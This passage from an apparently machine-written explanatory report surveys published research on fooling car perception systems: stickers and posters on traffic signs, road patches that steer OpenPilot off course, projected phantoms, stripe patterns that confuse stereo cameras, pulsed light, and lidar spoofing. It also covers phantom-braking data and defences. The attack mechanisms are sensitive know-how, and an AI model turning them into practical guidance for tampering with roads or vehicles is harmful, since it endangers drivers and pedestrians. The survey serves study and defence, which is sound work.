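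They turned this into two formulas. Let *d* be the distance over which the detector would normally find the sign, divided into *n* equal stretches, and let *fᵢ* be the attack's success rate per frame in stretch *i*. A car that travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to register a sign has *k* = *d*/(*nvt*) chances to do so in each stretch. The probability that the attack succeeds against the whole system is then

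hiding: ∏ᵢ *fᵢ*ᵏ

appearing: 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − *fᵢ*)ᵏ.

Suppose a car has ten chances to register a sign, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each. A hiding attack must succeed all ten times, so it works on 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it fails on one approach in ten billion. Even with a 10% chance each time, it would produce a false sign on about 65% of approaches. At equal success rates per chance, an appearing attack is therefore never harder than a hiding attack.

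Like the earlier frame-by-frame example, this assumes the chances are independent, which they rarely are. If all ten outcomes were always the same, the car would in effect have only one chance, and both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. The true figure for the hiding attack is probably between 35% and 90%.

Wang and colleagues then measured printed stop-sign attacks outdoors, at distances of up to 30 metres, and applied the formulas for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and registration times of up to a second. The Robust Physical Perturbations attack, tested on the detector used to design it, hid the sign in 56.8% of frames. It worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Those failures at close range would be enough for a car with memory to register the sign, and the attack's modelled success rate fell to 6.6%.

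For transfers, the group averaged the results over six other detectors. The last column gives the outcome on the real cars.

| Hiding attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Frames, six other detectors | With memory modelled | Runs on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 3 of 30 |
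| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 30 |

Zhao's group also designed an appearing attack, which succeeded on only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack when tested on the detector used to design it. When memory was modelled, the appearing attack had the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. When the attacks were transferred to other detectors, the rates were 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

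Refinements to an attack also make less difference against a car with memory. Zhao and colleagues had proposed nesting one pattern inside another so that an appearing attack works both near and far. When Wang's group added this to Robust Physical Perturbations, the success rate per frame rose by 22 percentage points, but the modelled success rate against a car with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

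The formulas don't cover attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on what the car does when it first reads 25 mph and later 45. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away, but if the latest reading replaces the first, the attack has to work close to the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

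### Does memory explain the failures?

When memory is modelled, the average success rate for transferred hiding attacks is 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% measured on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that memory may be a major reason the attacks failed.

Their results for individual cars fit this explanation less well. If memory were the main protection, the car without it should have been the easiest to fool, but all six attacks on that car failed. The car they did fool keeps detected stop signs in memory, so the stickers must have prevented it from detecting the sign at any point in the approach, on three runs out of three, with two different attacks.

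One car without memory is too few to rule the explanation out, and the scoring may have made the comparison less clear. If a brief appearance of the stop sign on the dashboard counted as a correct reading, then a single detection was enough to defeat the attack on that car too. Even so, the pattern suggests that which car was vulnerable depended more on differences between the detectors than on memory. Wang and colleagues guess that the vulnerable car's maker may have been slow to adopt newer models, or may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make a real stop sign easier to hide. They could not check either guess from outside. Maps cannot explain why the other cars resisted the attack, because no map contains temporary signs on the roof of a car park.

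The low speed of the tests also matters. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to register it. It has about 18 chances at 5 mph, but only three at 30 mph. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would hide it for the whole approach 15% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, since a slow car's camera view barely changes from one second to the next. But if memory does protect cars, it protects them best at the speed used in these tests, and some of the attacks that failed on the roof might do better at normal road speeds.

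### Demonstrations on single cars

Before this study, the evidence from real cars consisted of individual demonstrations. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis and colleagues reported that their printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In the best-known case, from 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X with cameras from the supplier Mobileye, read it as 85 mph.

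McAfee began with several stickers designed to fool a classifier in its own laboratory. The researchers removed them one at a time to see when the attack would stop working, and found that one small piece of black tape was enough. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. According to Business Insider, Mobileye replied that a human could have misread the sign too.

One of the cars also acted on the false limit. Its cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera read, and in a test the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph before the driver braked. The driver had to double-tap a lever to switch the cruise control on, and the attack apparently worked only with the first version of the feature. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera read the sign correctly, though McAfee tested it only briefly.

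In Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, other researchers fooled a Mobileye 630 Pro without altering any sign. They used a drone to project a picture of a speed-limit sign onto a building as a Renault carrying the device drove past. The speed limit that the device reported to the driver rose from 30 to 90 km/h. The car did not speed up, because the device only informs the driver. The projection looked like a real speed-limit sign, so the network classified it correctly, but the system did not detect that it was a projection.

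Jia and colleagues tested their attacks on a new car whose model they did not name. It recognised only speed limits, so they altered a 40 km/h sign, once to hide it and once to make the car read it as something else. The car did not display the correct limit either time, but they tried each attack only once. In separate drives at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded on 96% of frames against their own YOLO v5 detector. When Wang's group rebuilt that attack, it failed on all four of the cars they tested.

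Ma and colleagues (2025) later drove two production cars from leading brands past their DiffSign posters, the generated pictures that detectors mistake for signs. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of runs. The group tested a false 5 km/h limit on both cars and a false "children crossing" sign on one, with posters straight ahead and off to the side. They drove each arrangement ten times while a researcher in the back seat watched the displays. After every run, they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory.

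This is what the formulas predict for appearing attacks on cars with memory, but it does not show that memory was responsible. DiffSign also transfers unusually well on single frames, so it might have fooled cars without memory too. Neither group compared hiding and appearing attacks directly by testing both on the same car. For now, the evidence from cars suggests that false signs are a more serious threat than hidden ones.

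Researchers staged all these attacks. McAfee said somebody could use its method to cause harm, but described the work as "highly academic at this time". That judgement applied to 2020, when few cars acted on the signs they read.

### Wrong limits on ordinary roads

McAfee's strip of tape changed the sign about as much as dirt or damage might, so a system that it can mislead will also make mistakes without an attacker. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* warns owners about faded, turned or damaged signs, signs on bends or high above the road, and signs under frost, snow or dirt. Auto-Medienportal, a German motoring news service, adds branches in summer and parked lorries to the list. A camera can also correctly read a sign that applies to a different road, such as the slip road beside a motorway.

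Neither source reports how often each of these causes an error. The best overall figures come from tests of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024. ISA finds the speed limit with a camera, a map or both, displays it and warns a driver who exceeds it. Some versions also keep the car within the limit unless the driver overrides them.

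The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out how manufacturers must test ISA for approval. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, a car must show the correct limit for at least 90% of a test drive of about 250 miles and display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

Measuring by distance is lenient because most of any drive takes place between changes of speed limit. On a drive with nine kilometres of main road and one kilometre through a village in the middle, a system that misses the lower limit throughout the village is still correct for 90% of the distance. Yet it has got one of the two changes wrong, in the place where people are most likely to be crossing.

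Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, therefore counted changes of limit instead. Its team drove three cars for more than three weeks and a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. They did not treat a delay of up to two seconds as an error. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car:

| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by changes of limit |
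|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars had the speed limit right for more than 90% of the distance driven. But a driver who passes 20 speed-limit changes in a day would see about two errors in the BMW and five in the MG. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, suggested that cars should get at least 90% of speed-limit changes right, which only the BMW would achieve.

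The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW's were less frequent but much larger. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph.

These figures measure the whole system, not just the camera. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating body, says the hybrid version of the MG combines map data with camera images. In such a car, an outdated map can cause an error even when the sign is clear. Al-Ani blamed poor map data for some of the Tesla's errors in the countryside. The Tesla also had trouble with electronic LED signs. Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham considers their systems representative of about 10% of those in new cars.

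The ordinary error rates are not directly comparable with the 6.67% for deliberate attacks, although they look higher. The attack rate applies only when somebody has altered a sign, while ordinary errors can occur at every change of speed limit, so most drivers must encounter them far more often. Ordinary errors occur wherever a sign happens to be dirty or a map out of date, but an attacker can choose the junction where a mistake would do the most damage.

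Either kind of error is more dangerous when the car acts on it. Thatcham warns that if ISA is linked to adaptive cruise control, a false limit can make a car brake or accelerate sharply, much as the altered sign did in McAfee's test. Al-Ani recommends that cars reject speed limits not used in the country where they are driving. This check would rule out a 100 mph reading in Britain, but not a 60 mph reading in a 30 mph zone.

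More commonly, drivers lose patience and switch the system off. The rules allow this, but the system comes back on at the next start. Some of the irritation comes from the warnings, which can sound when the driver is only one kilometre per hour over the limit, according to Auto-Medienportal. The German motoring club ADAC supports the off switch because it considers ISA insufficiently tested.

Better measurements may be coming. In EU law, *Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020) requires the Commission to evaluate the error rate of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in real driving. Euro NCAP rated the speed assistance in the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series (a rating that also covers the i5) as "adequate" after 60 miles on the road and further checks on a test track, but it is now introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries. In the United States, the insurer-funded IIHS's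 draft *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026) includes requirements for how cars display the speed limit.

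## What makes cars misjudge lanes and obstacles?

Misjudging a lane or an obstacle is more likely to affect steering or braking than misreading a speed limit, because lane keeping and emergency braking act without waiting for the driver. A misread speed limit often only puts a wrong number on the dashboard. Most lane and obstacle errors have ordinary causes, such as worn lane markings, low sun or pedestrians in dark clothing. Researchers can also cause many of them deliberately with a patch on the road, a projector or a flashing light.

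### Worn paint, roadworks and bends

Lane lines barely change from one frame to the next, so many lane-detection networks reuse information from earlier frames, as Sato, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020). This helps with short gaps in the paint. Long stretches of faded line are harder to handle, as are tyre marks, sealed cracks and shadow edges that run along the road like lane lines.

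Roadworks can leave two conflicting sets of lines and often change the lane's width. Suppose one line has worn away and the software fills it in by assuming a lane 3.6 metres wide. If roadworks have narrowed the lane to 2.8 metres, the software puts the centre 1.8 metres from the visible line instead of 1.4. A car 1.8 metres wide that follows this centre passes within 10 centimetres of the lane's far edge.

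A car that loses track of a lane line on a bend has little time to recover. At 72 km/h on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car that continues straight ahead is a metre off course after one second. A tight bend may also need more steering than the system can apply. Following a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* takes a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 72 km/h, that is 4 m/s² for a 100-metre radius, so a system limited to 3 m/s² would drift towards the outside of the bend even if its camera detected both lines perfectly.

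Glare and rain affect the camera image. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) studied such disturbances in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which make a real vehicle part of the control cycle. Disturbing the camera often caused abrupt steering changes, so driving could become unstable even when the average error was small. Offline measurements, made without the vehicle in the loop, were at best moderately associated with the results of these tests and did not reliably identify the most harmful disturbances. For lane detectors, as for sign detectors, accuracy on individual frames is therefore a poor guide to what the car will do.

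### Stickers and dirty patches

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed that a few small stickers on the road could lead a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane. The car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, treated the stickers as a lane line. Sato and colleagues objected that the road had no lane lines at that point, so the test fell outside the conditions lane keeping is designed for. They asked whether an attacker could steer a car out of a properly marked lane before an attentive driver could react.

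The Dirty Road Patch is a printed pattern in shades of grey that resembles a stained road repair. It leaves the real lane lines unchanged but makes the network detect lines that bend to one side. Misleading the network on one frame would have almost no effect, because the car limits steering changes to at most 1.25 degrees per frame, which at 45 mph moves it about 0.3 millimetres sideways. The pattern has to work on a series of frames, and the camera's view in each one depends on how far the earlier frames have turned the car. The researchers therefore simulated the car's movement while they optimised the pattern.

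The attacks targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in ordinary cars. An attack counted as successful if it pushed the car 0.735 metres off course on a motorway, or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances are enough to take a typical American car out of its lane, and 2.5 seconds is an average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, at least 97.5% of attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. Fewer than 15% of 100 people surveyed said they would take over driving if they saw either of the two subtler versions of the attack.

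The patch had to be large. It always succeeded when it was 36 metres long, but only 66% of the time at 12 metres. Painting false white lines over the same area worked in 54% of scenarios at 36 metres and 2.5% at 12 metres. Small stickers like Tencent's would therefore have little effect on a road whose real lines are visible, at least with this software.

Sato and colleagues never drove a car over a full-size patch, because they had no private test track and could not legally or ethically use a public road. They tested the parts of the attack separately:

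- They photographed a printed patch on a model road at one-twelfth scale with a real OpenPilot camera. The software chose a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees intended, and the effect persisted in 12 lighting conditions.
- In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry from all 18 starting positions.
- In a real Toyota Camry, they fed the false lane lines directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten trials, although its emergency braking was switched on.

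Together these tests are strong evidence against OpenPilot as it was in 2020. The last one is weaker evidence about emergency braking, since cardboard reflects radar poorly and does not look like a vehicle or a pedestrian. The attack also required full knowledge of the lane-detection network. When the researchers tried patches on versions of OpenPilot with different networks, 63% transferred on average. They did not test any other manufacturer's system.

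Later work has not closed the gap between these experiments and a production car on a real road. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also inserted the effects of patches into the network's output instead of using physical patches. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged drawn lines less effective than the patch but more worrying in practice, because they take much less effort. Other researchers have used shadows as false markings, but these depend heavily on the time of day and the weather, according to *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

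### People and vehicles that go undetected

Emergency braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce police-reported pedestrian crashes during the day but not at night, according to research cited in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2024). Kidd and Spivey tested for the insurer-funded IIHS whether brighter clothing or street lighting would help these systems work at night. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, and the lighting ranged from none to the federally recommended 20 lux.

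The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one scenario, as Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* reports. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 did not slow for the dummy in any lighting when it wore reflective strips. Human drivers recognise a person by how strips on the limbs move. According to Kidd, quoted in CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*, the moving strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors, but IIHS does not know why, or how many other makes have the same weakness.

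The CR-V had already earned an "advanced" rating in the standard IIHS night test (Carrier Management, 2025). The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The rating was accurate for a pedestrian in dark clothes but did not show that safety clothing could make the result worse.

Stationary vehicles are also hard to identify because radar measures closing speed, and everything that stands still approaches at the car's own speed, whether it is a stopped lorry, a bridge or a metal sign. Braking for every such echo would stop the car constantly, so designers have often made radar discount these echoes and relied on the camera for confirmation. But the camera's network has been trained mostly on ordinary vehicles in ordinary positions, so it may not recognise an overturned lorry or a trailer standing across the road as either a vehicle or open road.

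Flashing emergency lights add to both problems. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a car fitted with red and blue lights, with the lights off for 15 seconds and then on for 15 seconds. They ran four public detectors on the recording. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated in time with the flashes and at moments fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors, low enough for many systems to discard the detection. The effect appeared mainly in the dark. It also appeared in recordings from six other driver-assistance cameras, and adding a tracker did not remove it.

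The experiment did not test Tesla's detectors, so it cannot show what caused the 16 crashes. Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, which said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, it focused on the driver. It found that the controls and warnings were sometimes insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision, and Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot.

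### Braking for nothing

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car slows sharply on an empty road. American regulators have collected thousands of reports of such false activations:

| Cars | Function that braked | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | Cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | AEB | 1,294 complaints to the regulator | 31 complaints alleging a crash | 50 complaints alleging an injury |
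| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | AEB | 475 | 3 | 8 people |

The Tesla investigation covered 695,000 cars, with about one report for every 27 cars. NHTSA (2026) closed it in June 2026 after more than four years. Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds takes a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. Many complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Some of the data also fitted the timing of Tesla's decision in mid-2021 to stop using radar and rely on cameras alone.

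Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

Honda's figures look worse for safety, although there are fewer reports. This is probably because emergency braking is designed to brake much harder than cruise control, which gives the driver behind less time to react. Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the fault or called the behaviour normal. NHTSA has since closed the CR-V and Accord investigation. It estimated that 295,125 Insight and Passport cars might be affected.

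These counts are not failure rates, because many drivers never report a false activation and publicity produces waves of complaints, as NHTSA observed in the Tesla case. Manufacturers also struggle to find such faults before a car goes on sale. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) argues that simulations and test tracks cannot reproduce the full variety of real traffic, so only long road trials reveal unknown triggers. Even in those trials, engineers often have to judge by eye whether the car was right to brake.

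### Projected pedestrians and lane lines

In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed that projected images can cause false activations. Researchers at the university also projected a false speed limit onto a building. *bAdvertisement* (2022) calls such images phantoms and defines them as two-dimensional representations of an object that deceive a driver-assistance system, causing anything from a false alarm to sudden braking or swerving.

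According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), showing the images for 0.42 seconds was enough to fool a Tesla, and 0.125 seconds was enough to fool a Mobileye system. At 20 frames per second, that is about eight frames for the Tesla and two or three for the Mobileye system. A driver could easily miss an image that brief or dismiss it as a reflection. The researchers also used a drone to project false lane lines onto a road at night, and a Tesla Model S followed them.

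A projection works differently from the Dirty Road Patch, whose pattern exploits a flaw in one particular network. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used a projector to cast false lane lines onto a test track, and describes them as plausible features that exploit what the model is meant to do. A more accurate network would not necessarily resist this attack, and a sharper camera may even reproduce the false image more faithfully, because the system would still lack information about whether the object has any depth.

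### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Two cameras side by side can provide that depth. A nearby object appears in a noticeably different position in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the shift is *d* pixels, the distance is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* the distance between the cameras. With *f* at 1,000 pixels and the cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 20 metres ahead shifts by 15 pixels.

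Software measures the shift by finding the same point in both images, which is difficult on a repeating pattern because the stripes look alike. If the stripes in this example are five pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 10 or 20 pixels. The car then seems to be 30 or 15 metres away.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, using simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test site. The university does not name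 the devices or state whether the real vehicle was moving, so its account establishes an error in measured distance but not an emergency stop on the road.

Earlier attacks on stereo cameras used patterns optimised for a particular model. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that these patterns transferred poorly to other models. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures worked much better as physical patches with regular gaps between them. The Florida result is broader because the ambiguity comes from the geometry of matching, which all stereo systems share. An ordinary fence can therefore have the same effect without an attacker.

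A distance error affects braking even when the car still detects the obstacle. In highway tests for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), overestimating the distance by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average. At 100 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in that time. Underestimating the distance made emergency braking 46% more frequent.

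### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera has to capture darkness and sunlight in the same image. Many cameras do this by taking several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merging them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. This relies on the light staying constant between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a pulsed light. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture can come out too bright or, more surprisingly, too dark.

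The eight test devices were mostly not car cameras: an iPhone 16 Pro, a Kodak camera, two home security cameras, three Raspberry Pi cameras and a comma 3X, the device that runs OpenPilot. Half of the iPhone's frames and a third of one security camera's frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same strength. Other devices mainly produced brighter images. One Raspberry Pi camera without HDR also darkened severely in 27% of frames, so HDR's merging of exposures cannot explain every failure.

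Only the comma 3X was tested in a car, which stayed parked with the light three metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter amid glare. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under the pulsed light it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal decisions, so they do not know whether a moving car would have braked, continued or handed control to the driver.

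Distance and daylight would limit the attack on a road. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it was slight even at close range. A car at 30 mph covers 10 metres in three-quarters of a second, which is long enough to matter if a pedestrian steps out at that moment, but much shorter than the exposure in the parked car.

### When a second sensor helps

Adding a sensor reduces errors only if the car has a good rule for handling disagreements. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a false obstacle 1% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles, but the rate at which it brakes for false ones rises to almost 2%. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it misses almost 2% but brakes for false ones only 0.01% of the time. Darkness,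 rain and unusual objects can affect both sensors at once, so the real benefit is smaller.

Lidar would reveal most projected pedestrians, because it measures the shape of the scene and a projection has no depth. *The State of AI Ethics Report* makes this point about more highly automated cars, citing companies such as Cruise. Radar and lidar should also expose the stereo error, since they measure distance without matching two images. A second camera gives less protection, because a stereo system needs good images from both cameras. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies how optical damage to the camera distorts depth estimates.

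Pulsed light leaves radar and lidar unaffected, so they may still detect a pedestrian the camera has lost. Domeke and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that a car may continue to rely on a corrupted image if nothing marks it as faulty. They add that radar and lidar may not recover lane markings, the content of signs or the colour of traffic lights. A false lane line is therefore much harder to catch than a false pedestrian. A detailed map can be used to check lane lines, but not where roadworks have moved the lane since the last update.

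Evidence from cars on sale is mixed on whether radar helps. Reports of phantom braking in Teslas partly matched the removal of radar, which suggests that radar had been filtering out some false obstacles. Honda's CR-V combines radar with a camera, yet owners reported false braking, and the 2023 model failed to slow for a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. Radar can detect an object, but the car still has to decide whether it is a person. If that decision depends on the camera, radar cannot correct it.

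Other sensors have weaknesses too. The University of Florida (2022) reported that precisely timed lasers could erase moving pedestrians from lidar data. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to create false lidar obstacles in front of a moving automated vehicle with a safety driver on board. In every successful attack, the vehicle stopped for the false obstacle, braking abruptly when the obstacle appeared only a few metres ahead. Thermal cameras can detect people in the dark, but the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) describes how heat sources can make them miss real obstacles or register false ones.

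## Which defences for sign recognition work, and what do certified ones prove?

Radar and lidar cannot read signs, so engineers have to protect sign recognition in other ways. They can train the network on altered signs, filter or screen the camera image, or compare the result with earlier frames and a map. These measures stop some attacks, but nobody can say in advance which ones they will miss. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the result. The set is usually small, and many of the attacks that have fooled sign recognition with stickers, posters or light fall outside it.

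### Training on altered signs

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights *θ* to lower the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a limit *ε*:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value.

The training software attacks each batch of images, then trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

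*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) tried this on signs, using an attack that imitates natural damage. The researchers added the damage to half of the training images and retrained two classifiers. Retraining helped, but they still saw substantial room for improvement.

Training a network to withstand image changes usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, because it has to ignore fine detail that is normally informative. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists classifiers trained with a related method on small photographs of ten kinds of object. One trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 classified 83.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the same design trained for 8 levels.

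A sticker can change a pixel by 200 levels, which neither classifier was trained to handle. Attackers can generally switch to a kind of change that the training left out. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that defences without proofs often fail against unfamiliar patches, and even against familiar ones once attackers know how the defence works.

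### Filtering and screening the image

A filter alters the image before it reaches the network and is meant to destroy the attack but not the sign. Blurring and JPEG compression, for example, remove the fine patterns that many digital attacks depend on. Ma and colleagues tried five common filters against DiffSign, their method for generating pictures that a detector mistakes for signs. At high strength, four of the filters blocked some of the attacks, but enough still succeeded that the group judged the filters impractical for cars. DiffSign pictures probably survive because they rely on large shapes and colours, much as real signs do.

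More elaborate filters rebuild the image. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* tested two, one of which uses an image generator to remove the attack. Both made the classifiers considerably more robust than with no defence.

An attacker who knows the filter *h* can account for it by searching for a *δ* that raises *J*(*h*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) instead of *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*). Robust Physical Perturbations already accounts for distance and light in a similar way, since they also degrade the pattern before it reaches the network.

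Screening methods look for suspicious regions and remove them. Ma's group tested three, and the results show how hard it is to remove false signs without losing real ones:

- NAPGuard uses a second detection network to find patches. The detector still found 97% of ordinary signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time, about as often as in tests without a defence.
- SAC masks out suspicious regions. It lowered the attack's success rate to 58%.
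- NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that differ from ordinary images. It lowered the success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of ordinary signs.

With NutNet running, a false sign was about 11 times as likely as a real one to get through. The attack was not adapted to any of these defences, so an attacker who prepared for them might succeed even more often.

A fourth method, ContraNet, checks whether the features behind a classification fit the meaning of the picture. It detected DiffSign pictures without lettering but missed those with lettering, even when the lettering might have been illegible to people. Ma and colleagues nevertheless see promise in making detectors rely more on text. An attacker would then have to add convincing lettering, which would make the false sign easier for people to recognise.

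### Agreement with earlier frames and maps

A car photographs the same sign many times on each approach, so its software can take a majority vote. This reduces errors if the network usually reads the sign correctly, but increases them if it usually misreads it. For example, if the network misreads each of 20 frames independently with a probability of 30%, it will misread most of them on only 1.7% of approaches. If a sticker raises that probability to 70%, the network will misread most of the frames on 95% of approaches.

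Voting also takes time. At 20 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7.6 metres while the system collects the 11 matching results it needs. Spatial memorisation needs only one correct detection, but this makes appearing attacks easier.

A car can check the camera's reading against a map, which a sticker on a sign cannot change. If the map gives a limit of 30 and the camera reads 80, the car can keep the lower limit or ask the driver. But maps go out of date. Suppose the map is wrong for 2% of signs and somebody has altered one sign in 100,000. Among 100,000 signs, the outdated map causes 2,000 disagreements and the attacker causes one, so a car that always trusted the map would make 2,000 mistakes to avoid the one caused by the attacker.

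Always choosing the lower limit is not a solution either, because a false 5 km/h sign could then stop traffic on a motorway. Rejecting limits that the country does not use, as Thatcham's Al-Ani recommends, barely reduces ordinary accuracy but still lets plausible false limits through.

Any such check works best if the car keeps its sources separate until it compares them. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about combining sensors. If the software merges raw data or features early, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared description before the car has checked that data.

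### How far randomised smoothing reaches

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, turns any classifier into one with a provable margin. The software adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value, classifies the noisy image, and repeats this thousands of times. It returns the most frequent class, A, which has probability *p*A. The runner-up, B, has probability *p*B.

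An attacker then changes the image by *δ*, whose size is ‖*δ*‖ = √(Σ *δᵢ*²). The noise distribution does not change, so the cloud of noisy images moves by that distance. Any proof must establish how far the probability of A could fall.

The worst case is a flat boundary, with all the images that the network labels A on one side, and an attack that moves the cloud straight towards the other side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, establishes that no other arrangement is worse. Measured along the direction of the attack, the noise follows a bell curve. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The original image must then lie *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*A) from the boundary. The attack shortens that distance by ‖*δ*‖, so the probability of A is still at least

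Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ* ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + ‖*δ*‖/*σ* ).

A remains the most frequent class as long as the first value exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, one can compare the expressions inside the brackets and solve for ‖*δ*‖. The result cannot change if ‖*δ*‖ is smaller than

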